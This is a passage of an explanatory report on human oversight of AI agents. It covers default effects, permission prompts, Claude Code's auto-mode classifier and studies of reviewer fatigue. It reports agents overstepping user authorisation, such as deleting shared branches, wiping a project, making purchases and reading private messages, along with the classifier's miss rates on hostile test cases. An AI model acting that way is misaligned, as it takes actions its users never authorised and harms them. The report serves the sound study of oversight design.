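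Outside the laboratory, nobody randomly assigns the agent a side, but it will still tend to favor certain options. Cornelißen reports that when the researchers gave the agent no side to take, it picked the same set of five options in 91% of runs. Many analysts who use the same agent could therefore end up with the same methods without having chosen them. The study covers one task with synthetic data. Its participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, which probably made them more willing to follow the agent.

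Some designers try to show users these choices at a less disruptive time. *Sidecar*, the system in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), shows "decision cards" while the agent is still working. Each card names a choice the agent made that the user's request didn't specify, such as a formula for calculating quantities. The user would otherwise be waiting, so reading a card takes less time away from other work than a longer review at the end. If the user ignores the card, the agent's choice still stands.

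### Pre-selected buttons and starting modes

A review window can open with "approve" already highlighted, so that pressing Enter accepts the output. This differs from executing by default because nothing happens if the reviewer is away. A reviewer who is present saves only a mouse movement, but that may be enough to affect the decision after forty similar requests, when pressing the same key again clears the forty-first.

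Highlighting "reject" instead would turn careless keypresses into false rejections, which are safer in some settings but make work for somebody else. Highlighting neither button removes the default, so the reviewer has to pick one. Reviewers can still approve out of habit, though, because they soon learn where "approve" is on the screen.

A system's starting mode has a wider effect, because leaving it unchanged affects every action that follows. A coding agent might ask before each command unless the user turns the requests off, or run commands without asking unless the user turns requests on. The retirement plan is a closer parallel here than the organ donation form, because employees chose once, or failed to choose, and then lived with the result for years. If 800 of 1,000 users never open the settings, the company that ships the software has chosen the form of oversight for those 800.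 Anthropic made such a choice when it switched Claude Code's default to automatic checking.

Users will probably switch from the mode that asks permission to the automatic mode more often than the reverse, even if they had no clear preference at the start. Each permission request reminds users that the requests exist and gives irritated users a reason to look for the setting that turns them off. In the automatic mode, nothing interrupts users or prompts them to reconsider whether the mode is suitable.

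### Whether hurried people follow defaults more

White and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure directly in a series of experiments on giving to charity. Participants could donate an extra $0.10 they had earned. The default was to donate the money for some participants and to keep it for others. In most of the experiments that varied the time allowed, people had either 2 seconds to decide or as long as they liked.

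Pooling their experiments, which had 2,359 participants in total, White and colleagues estimated the following donation rates.

| Time to decide | Donation is the default | Keeping the money is the default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 78% | 33% | 45 points |
| Longer | 61% | 51% | 10 points |

The default changed the outcome for nearly half of the participants when they had little time, and for about a tenth when they had more. The largest experiment, which White and colleagues preregistered and ran with a representative US sample of 637 people, gave a similar result. With unlimited time, 66% donated under one default and 64% under the other.

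Some people may not have managed to click within two seconds, in which case the default took effect, just as an AI output executes when a countdown ends. The experiment therefore models a time-out well, but not a reviewer who has one minute instead of three. In the same large experiment, the default made a bigger difference when people didn't know about the two-second limit (65 points) than when they did (46 points). White and colleagues think that knowing about the limit led people to correct for the default. It may also have made them click sooner. Either explanation gives designers a reason to show reviewers how long they have before an output takes effect.

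The amount at stake was also tiny. Reviewers who might harm a patient or lose their job would presumably try harder to finish in time, though they still could not review a page of text in 2 seconds.

*Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* describes an experiment that seems to contradict these results. In it, 840 people in the UK chose from a list of environmentally friendly features for a new flat while remembering a pattern of dots, which was easy for some and very hard for others. Half of the participants saw the list with every feature already selected, and they chose more features than the other half. This effect was statistically equivalent under the easy and hard patterns, meaning any difference was too small to matter by a standard set in advance. In a second experiment, asking people to think carefully before choosing did not weaken the default effect either.

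The two sets of findings are compatible if what matters is whether people can act in time. People can still untick a box while trying to remember dots, but not after their two seconds have run out. On this reading, a distracted reviewer would be no more likely than an undistracted one to keep a pre-filled answer, but a reviewer who has run out of time would leave many more outputs to the default. The choices also differed in kind, and nobody in the flat experiment had to find an error, which probably takes more concentration than deciding whether to have solar panels.

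Effort may matter more when a choice is difficult to work out. In *Defaults with Misaligned Incentives*, Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues (2021) had people buy insurance against losses in 12 rounds. Participants saw only 10 of the 100 squares that determined their risk, while the simulated seller knew all of them. The default was no insurance in one version and full insurance in the other. The amount people bought differed significantly between the two versions, mainly because many kept the default.

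Ortmann and colleagues explain this with a simple model of thinking time. A person chooses the time t that maximises

r(t) − c × t,

where r(t) is the expected gain from thinking for t minutes and c is the cost of a minute. Suppose the first minute of thought improves the result by 3 and the second by another 1. If a minute costs 2, the person thinks for one minute. If it costs 4, the person doesn't think at all and takes the default. The cost c plays the same part as v, the value of the reviewer's time, in the expected-cost model, so a longer queue should make people keep more defaults.

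They tested whether effort explains the default effect by removing the benefit of hurrying. Left to themselves, participants took about 16 seconds per decision. In another version, they had to stay on each screen for 45 seconds. With the fixed wait, people kept the default less often, and purchases no longer differed significantly between the two defaults. That doesn't prove the effect had disappeared, but it is still the most direct support for effort as a cause. Waiting may not always help, however. *Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* reviews work by Steffel and colleagues (2016), who found that forcing people to take longer did not weaken a default, but having them state their preferences first did.

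The insurance experiment also shows how a default can work against buyers when the person who sets it has other interests. In the researchers' simulations, a buyer ended with 137.0 points on average without insurance and 125.4 with full insurance, and the seller gained the difference. Some buyers might willingly pay that much for certainty. The others would lose money because someone else had filled in the form, and they would be the people for whom thinking took the most effort. The experimenters set these defaults, not a real company, but a vendor that earns more when customers use its agent more has a similar reason to prefer a starting mode with few interruptions, whether or not that mode suits the customer.

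One way to avoid this problem is to set no default and make people choose. In the organ donation experiment, this showed that the opt-in form had understated people's willingness to donate. But choosing takes attention that a busy reviewer needs for other work. *Passive Choices and Cognitive Spillovers* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2019) studied this with people who had another task competing for their attention. Prompting them to choose actively made them less passive and improved their decisions, but they did worse on the other task.

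Time spent on one output often leaves less time for the rest of the queue. If the reviewer in the 200-output example spends three minutes on each output, 150 outputs take 450 minutes. If the software then requires an explicit choice on every field, adding half a minute per output, the reviewer reaches only about 128 in the same time, and the number left to the default rises from 50 to 72. The added choices are worthwhile only if they help the reviewer catch enough additional errors in the 128 to make up for the 22 outputs no longer reviewed. If the system executes unreviewed outputs by default, those 22 let through 0.44 errors on average, so the reviewer needs to catch few additional errors to offset them. If the system holds unreviewed outputs, the backlog grows instead.

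### How large the effects are

In their meta-analysis, Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average default effect of d = 0.68, a difference between groups of 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would choose an option when there is no default, an effect of this size would raise that share to roughly three quarters when the option is the default.

The average is a poor guide to any particular case. White and colleagues point out that effects in individual studies ranged from about −0.5 to 2, and that the features the researchers examined explained very little of the variation. Some defaults backfired. In one study, 75% of parents agreed to have their sons vaccinated against HPV when they had to opt in, compared with 52% when vaccination was the default. Parents may have resented the pressure or wondered about the motive. Professionals who think a default encroaches on their judgement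 could react the same way.

Studies that find an effect are also more likely to be published, which inflates the averages. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies of various nudges, including defaults, and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for publication bias, and the estimate fell to 0.04. An effect of that size would move the share in the example above from 50% to about 52%. The correction applies to nudges as a whole, and the effects varied so much that some kinds of nudge may still work well. It is a reason to distrust the average of 0.43, but it doesn't show that defaults have no effect.

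Nudges have had smaller effects in large public programmes than in trials published in journals. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published academic trials with all the trials run by two US "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services. The academic trials raised the share of people who took the desired action by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the nudge units' trials raised it by 1.4. Selective publication accounts for much of the gap. The nudge units mostly changed letters, emails and other messages, so the smaller figure is a better forecast for a reminder to review carefully than for a change in the default from execute to hold.

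If the system holds outputs that no reviewer reaches, they have no effect until someone acts. This follows from how the software works, so a designer doesn't need a psychological effect size to predict it. It is uncertain how a default changes the behaviour of reviewers who are present, and almost all the evidence on this comes from donors, savers, shoppers and patients. In the two experiments on AI agents, people reviewed an AI's choices or worked alongside it, but neither experiment compared executing outputs by default with holding them, or varied how much time people had.

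## Permission prompts for AI agents, and the switch to automatic checking

Coding agents are the fullest recent test of hold by default. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code runs commands on the user's own computer, where a mistake can delete files or publish private data. Until August 2026, it normally waited for the user's approval before running such a command. Anthropic then gave the job of approving commands to a second AI model for most subscribers, and published figures on how users had answered the prompts.

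### What a permission prompt asks

Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a page of the Claude Code manual, shows a typical prompt. The agent wants to run a program's tests, so the prompt gives a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and a question, "Do you want to proceed?" The user has four possible answers:

- Yes
- Yes, and don't ask again for this kind of command
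- Yes, and switch to auto mode
- No

Three of the four options approve the command, and two of those also reduce the number of future prompts. Saying no is more disruptive because, unless the user types a reason, the agent stops working and the user has to tell it what to do next. A hurried user therefore has an incentive to approve the command regardless of whether it is safe.

The agent can read files in the project folder and run certain read-only commands without asking, but it needs approval to edit most files, run most other commands or fetch most web pages.

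Choosing "Don't ask again" creates an allow-rule, which lets matching actions through without a prompt. A rule for a command covers every future session in the same project, while permission to edit files lapses when the session ends. Users can also write rules by hand, including rules that always block an action.

A mode sets the default for a whole session. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six.

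| Mode | What runs without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files and a few other harmless actions |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, and some automatically checked commands, while the agent prepares a plan |
| Auto | Everything that the automatic check doesn't block |
| Don't ask | Reading and pre-approved tools, with everything else refused |
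| Bypass | Almost everything, with no check |

The manual recommends bypass mode only for isolated environments, where a mistake can't affect anything important. "Don't ask" mode refuses any action that would have needed a prompt, so it is a hold-by-default setting with no reviewer. It suits automated jobs that nobody is watching.

### How people answered, and how they switched prompts off

Anthropic compares users' 97% approval rate for permission prompts with their 39% rejection rate for plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting. Users may reject a plan only because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch problems. But people who approve commands without reviewing them evidently do consider some plans before deciding.

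Anthropic attributes the high approval rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more approval requests. Researchers have long seen a similar effect with security warnings. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that the prompts defeated the point of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

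Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a command typed to the operating system). Bypass mode removes nearly all review, but stopping the prompts for a command like `npm test` removes little, so we can't infer from the 62% how many users had switched review off. Bypass mode was on at the start of 25% of interactive sessions, which is better evidence, although some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, as the manual advises.

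More users were also writing their own rules. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many rules were extremely broad. Anthropic says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost any code, which is nearly as permissive.

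*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from 13 products. Failures of user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of the reports, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without permission prompts. One user turned off a protection against deletion so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The reports show how the damage happens but not how often, because people don't file reports when running an agent without prompts causes no trouble.

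### What the automatic check does

The automatic check in auto mode is a classifier, here an AI model that examines each proposed action and decides whether to allow or block it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the version it released in March 2026, which works in three steps:

1. The software lets through actions on a list of safe ones, along with file edits inside the project, which the user can usually undo.
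2. For anything else, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks if in doubt.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier reasons through the same material at greater length and makes the final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left those out so the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The analysts described in the previous section had no such protection.

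Much of the classifier's task is to work out what the user has authorised. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion would be irreversible.

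When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. A false rejection therefore usually makes the agent try again without involving the user, whereas an unnecessary prompt always takes some of the user's attention. In auto mode the software also ignores the broadest allow-rules, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip the check.

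Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick decision, then longer reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false rejections but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

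Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The classifier now misses 7% of Apollo's deliberately hostile test cases, down from 12%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

### How many dangerous commands people caught

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

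The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
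| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the reviewers and the classifier had both checked every command, together they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands (89.6%) and missed 110. Reviewers this inattentive would therefore have added very little to the classifier.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If the study didn't randomise when the command appeared, testers who got through 50 prompts may simply have been clicking faster from the start.

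Fatigue also explains only a small part of the failure. If all the testers had done as well as those who met the command early, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and more than four in five testers would still have missed it. Most of the misses must have other causes, such as low stakes, attention to the coding task or difficulty in reading the command.

The low stakes are a good reason to doubt the 13.6% figure. The testers weren't working on their own code, so an error would have done them little or no harm. In the expected-cost model, their L was close to zero, and checking was hardly worthwhile. People protecting their own files might do much better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made it easier to catch. Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many, they would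 catch only 41%.

The announcement doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier rejected in this experiment, so there is no direct measure of how well either distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones. Figures from elsewhere allow a rough estimate. If testers rejected 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which ordinary users reject prompts, their d′ would be about 0.8. If the classifier rejected 0.4% of them, as in March, its d′ would be about 3.9. A gap this large probably isn't due only to the classifier being more suspicious.

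### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database.

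Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm rated 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher for manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This evidence comes from real work, where errors have consequences, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the difference because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so people following that advice would have been doing work with more opportunities for serious harm, however well they checked.

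The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety system flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode, there would be about 6 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 7 in auto mode, even though auto mode has the lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the system flagged in each mode, so we can't tell from the comparison which mode produced less harm per session.

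### The new default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional preview. From August 14, new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen a default. Some users who had set their own default saw one prompt inviting them to switch. Manual approval remained the default at first for large business customers and those paying for direct access to the models, to give administrators time to review the change.

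Auto mode then became the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, starting with version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a user's guide in Chinese, dates that change to the September 25 update. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic's tests support the switch to automatic checking for users who were approving commands without reading them or had already turned on bypass mode. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping permission checks altogether. But Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully.

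Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Its own testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, but choosing to supervise one risky change is different from answering the fiftieth prompt of a session, and the experiment didn't measure how well people do in the first situation. The original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

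Automatic checking may lead people to give agents more work. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave agents running for hours, and longer runs give agents more opportunities to do damage. In the experiment, testers missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. If those rates held in real use, auto mode would let through fewer dangerous commands than human review unless agents attempted about eight times as many.

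Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and safety wasn't its only reason to prefer auto mode. It says business customers who use the mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though these customers may differ from the rest in other ways. Simon Willison, a software developer who wrote about the announcement in August, accepted that constant permission prompts don't keep people safe. But he noted that the classifier had missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

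### Whether better prompts could work

The 1,053-tester experiment compared the classifier with one kind of prompt. No group saw fewer prompts, clearer descriptions or the likely effects of a command, so the experiment can't show that people would fail with better-designed prompts.

The content of the prompt seems to matter. In 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the prompt didn't give users enough information to judge the action. A command to build a program can look routine even if it will run a script that changes files elsewhere on the computer.

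Zhong and colleagues propose that users review an agent's actions once the effects are visible. Their system, YoloFS, lets an agent change files but keeps the changes separate until the user accepts or discards them. The agent can work without waiting, and the user sees which files changed instead of guessing from the command. The system still asks before the agent reads a secret file, because a read can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual while needing less input from the user. Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether users would catch more harmful changes this way.

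### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages when nobody had asked it to.

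One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Prompts in all three groups described the action in plain language.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
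|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the actions and their order, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic-review group, but that difference wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

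Participants rarely used the rules to allow or forbid an action in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

A broad rule is hard to write when the same category contains both wanted and unwanted actions. For example, an agent that is never allowed to spend money can't book a ride to the airport. But this difficulty doesn't explain all the "ask" rules, because every private-data action in the study was overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked all of those actions without blocking any wanted ones. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", though they couldn't have known in advance what the agent would try to read.

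It is less clear why people with rules approved more overreach when the agent asked. Part of the reason is that the most cautious people had already chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But that can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which includes automatic blocks. Participants may have felt that their rules already protected them. They reported feeling as much in control as the other groups, but Yan didn't collect their reasons for approving.

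In the automatic-review group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had instead blocked the action in every uncertain case, as Claude Code's classifier does, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the eleven necessary actions. A good automatic check can therefore lose much of its value if it hands the decision back to a person.

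People in Yan's study who had to approve each action blocked 60% of the overreach, compared with the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. The figures aren't directly comparable because the actions, participants and frequency of errors differed. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. Those conditions should make review easier, which is a reason not to treat 13.6% as a general limit on human performance.

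The study used one scripted day with no real consequences. Yan also weakened the randomisation by assigning later recruits only to the rules group, to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the rules group did even worse, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than people who approved every action.

Yan suggests that software could use repeated answers to propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. If so, rules based on those approvals would turn careless clicks into standing permission.

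### How developers decide what to approve

Developers who carefully review an agent's code can still approve its actions without checking them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Checking the finished code can't make up for this, because an agent can leak a password without leaving a trace in the code.

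Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association persisted after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This suggests that awareness campaigns may not be a good remedy, though it doesn't show that learning about an incident makes people careless. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

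Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. These developers may be more careful in general, but the finding fits the idea that reviewers do better when they have something concrete to check.

Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These self-reports probably overstate how careful people are. Anthropic's testers were a different group, but their catch rate of 13.6% would be hard to explain if nearly half of them had read the prompts carefully.

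Developers check some permission prompts more carefully than others. More than three quarters of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. In the interviews and survey, scrutiny also varied with trust in the agent, the importance of the task and time pressure. Judging requests by how familiar they look saves time but offers little protection when a harmful command resembles a routine one.

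As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to approve fewer actions manually and interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's usage data from early 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's work steps to about 9%.

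Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. With experience, users thus move from approving actions towards vetoing them. This could be a sensible use of limited attention. Dhanorkar and colleagues likewise found that experienced developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. But the data don't show that the extra interruptions catch the errors that approval would have caught. Even experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of work steps.

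People mostly interrupt an agent to steer it, rather than to prevent damage. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, 65% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user can correct a mistaken approach several minutes after it begins, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it.

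## Making reviewers think before they approve

People can click through a permission prompt without thinking. Cognitive forcing designs make reviewers think before they accept an output. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI-assisted decisions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They argued that people rarely study each AI suggestion and its explanation, and instead decide whether to accept suggestions based on a general impression of how good the AI is.

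### Six designs and what they cost

The most demanding design makes reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer, to keep it from becoming their starting point. The benefits official would work out an award and enter it before the software showed the AI's draft. If working out an award takes ten minutes and checking a draft takes three, this adds at least seven minutes per case. The AI then saves no time and serves only as a second opinion.

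A forced wait hides the AI's answer for a fixed period, 30 seconds in Buçinca and colleagues' version. The researchers expected people to form a guess during the wait and then check the AI's answer against it. If the wait begins after the draft appears, the official has already seen the AI's figure and can't form a guess independently of it. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 80 drafts takes 40 minutes out of a four-hour session.

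Software can also hide the AI's answer until the reviewer asks for it. This adds only one click, but a hurried reviewer can click straight away. Hiding the answer is better suited to an AI that gives advice than to one whose output needs approval, because a reviewer who has to approve the output must open it eventually.

Another design prompts the reviewer to say why the output might be wrong or what it assumes. A fluent draft has no obvious point at which the reviewer would stop and doubt it, so the question provides one. Writing a reply might take a minute, compared with a few seconds for ticking a box.

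A partial answer makes the reviewer finish the AI's work. The software might show the payslip figures and the relevant rule but leave the official to calculate the award. The official then has no award to copy, and saves only the time it takes to find the figures. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, summarise a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when given partial solutions than when given no explanation. Complete solutions reduced this reliance further, so leaving out part of the answer does not always help.

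Finally, software can highlight doubtful passages so that reviewers don't skim everything at the same pace. This adds little reading time, but it requires a way to identify those passages.

### The first experiment with AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. Some worked alone, while others had suggestions from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The suggestions appeared either immediately, with an explanation, or through one of three forcing designs: participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. Each participant used two different arrangements.

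| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient more than three times as often with forcing as with explanations alone. But people without AI did much better than either group. Forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice.

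Forcing made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. These figures are rough, and the five-point loss could be chance. If the loss is real, it roughly cancels the 19-point gain on wrong suggestions, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. With an AI that was wrong 2% of the time, the same gains and losses would mean that forcing spoiled about 13 right decisions for each additional error it caught.

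Participants tended to handle wrong suggestions best when using the designs they trusted and liked least. Users may resist such designs, which could make them hard to introduce. An analysis of more than 100 studies, reported in Communications of the ACM, found that most people would rather avoid mental effort. However, participants' dislike of the forcing designs was mild on average. On a five-point scale, they rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with explanations, and their trust at 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 with explanations. Neither difference was statistically significant, though participants did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

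People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% in the half of participants who scored higher on this trait. In the other half it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both halves improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone. The higher-scoring half also liked forcing less than explanations, while the other half had no clear preference.

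The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, though a larger experiment might have found a difference. This experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer answering first, the slowest design, to a button that reveals the AI's suggestion. Participants also had no deadline.

### Answering first under a deadline

Swaroop and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether answering first still works when people are hurried. In their second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes on puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens, using rules and symptoms shown on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and a second-best or wrong one otherwise. Some participants saw its recommendation along with the puzzle, and others only after choosing a medicine themselves. Those under time pressure had timers showing a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, and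 those who answered first then had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider.

| | Flawed recommendations accepted | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, AI's answer first | 41% | 76 | 0.77 |
| No timer, own answer first | 36% | 79 | 0.79 |
| Timer, AI's answer first | 59% | 41 | 0.74 |
| Timer, own answer first | 44% | 55 | 0.76 |

The accuracy score gives half credit for choosing the second-best medicine. Without a timer, it made no significant difference whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's answer. With a timer, people accepted significantly fewer flawed recommendations if they had answered first. The timer raised acceptance by 18 percentage points when people saw the AI's answer first, but by only 8 points when they answered first.

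Answering first therefore protected hurried people from flawed recommendations, but they took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, about a third more, and their accuracy scores were not significantly higher. In 20 minutes, a person who takes 41 seconds per puzzle answers about 29 puzzles and accepts about 6.9 flawed recommendations. A person who answers first takes 55 seconds per puzzle, so they answer about 22 and accept about 3.8 flawed recommendations.

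Whether this is an improvement depends on the default. If the system executes by default, the seven or so puzzles the slower person never reached add another 3.0 flawed recommendations, for a total of 6.8, almost exactly as many as the faster person accepted. If the system holds by default, those puzzles wait and fewer flawed recommendations get through, but the backlog grows. An organisation that has reviewers answer first without changing the default or adding staff may just move its errors from the outputs people review to the ones they don't.

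La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, warn that such designs may be ineffective or even counterproductive when time is critical. Swaroop and colleagues' results suggest that lost time is the bigger worry. But their timers were only advisory, so a participant who needed 70 seconds could take them. A passport officer with a queue of passengers might enter any answer just to see the AI's.

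Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer may be worth the time only for some people and some cases. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who accepted many flawed recommendations early in the session tended to keep doing so. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, the half of participants who relied on the AI too much scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the AI's answer first. The other half scored about the same either way but were faster when they saw the AI's answer first.

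A designer could therefore require only those reviewers who had accepted too many errors to answer before seeing the AI's answer. But these figures come from a subgroup who saw a random mix of designs, and mixing may change behaviour. Without a timer, people in this subgroup accepted more flawed recommendations when the AI's answer came first than people who always saw the AI's answer first.

### When reviewers give up a right answer

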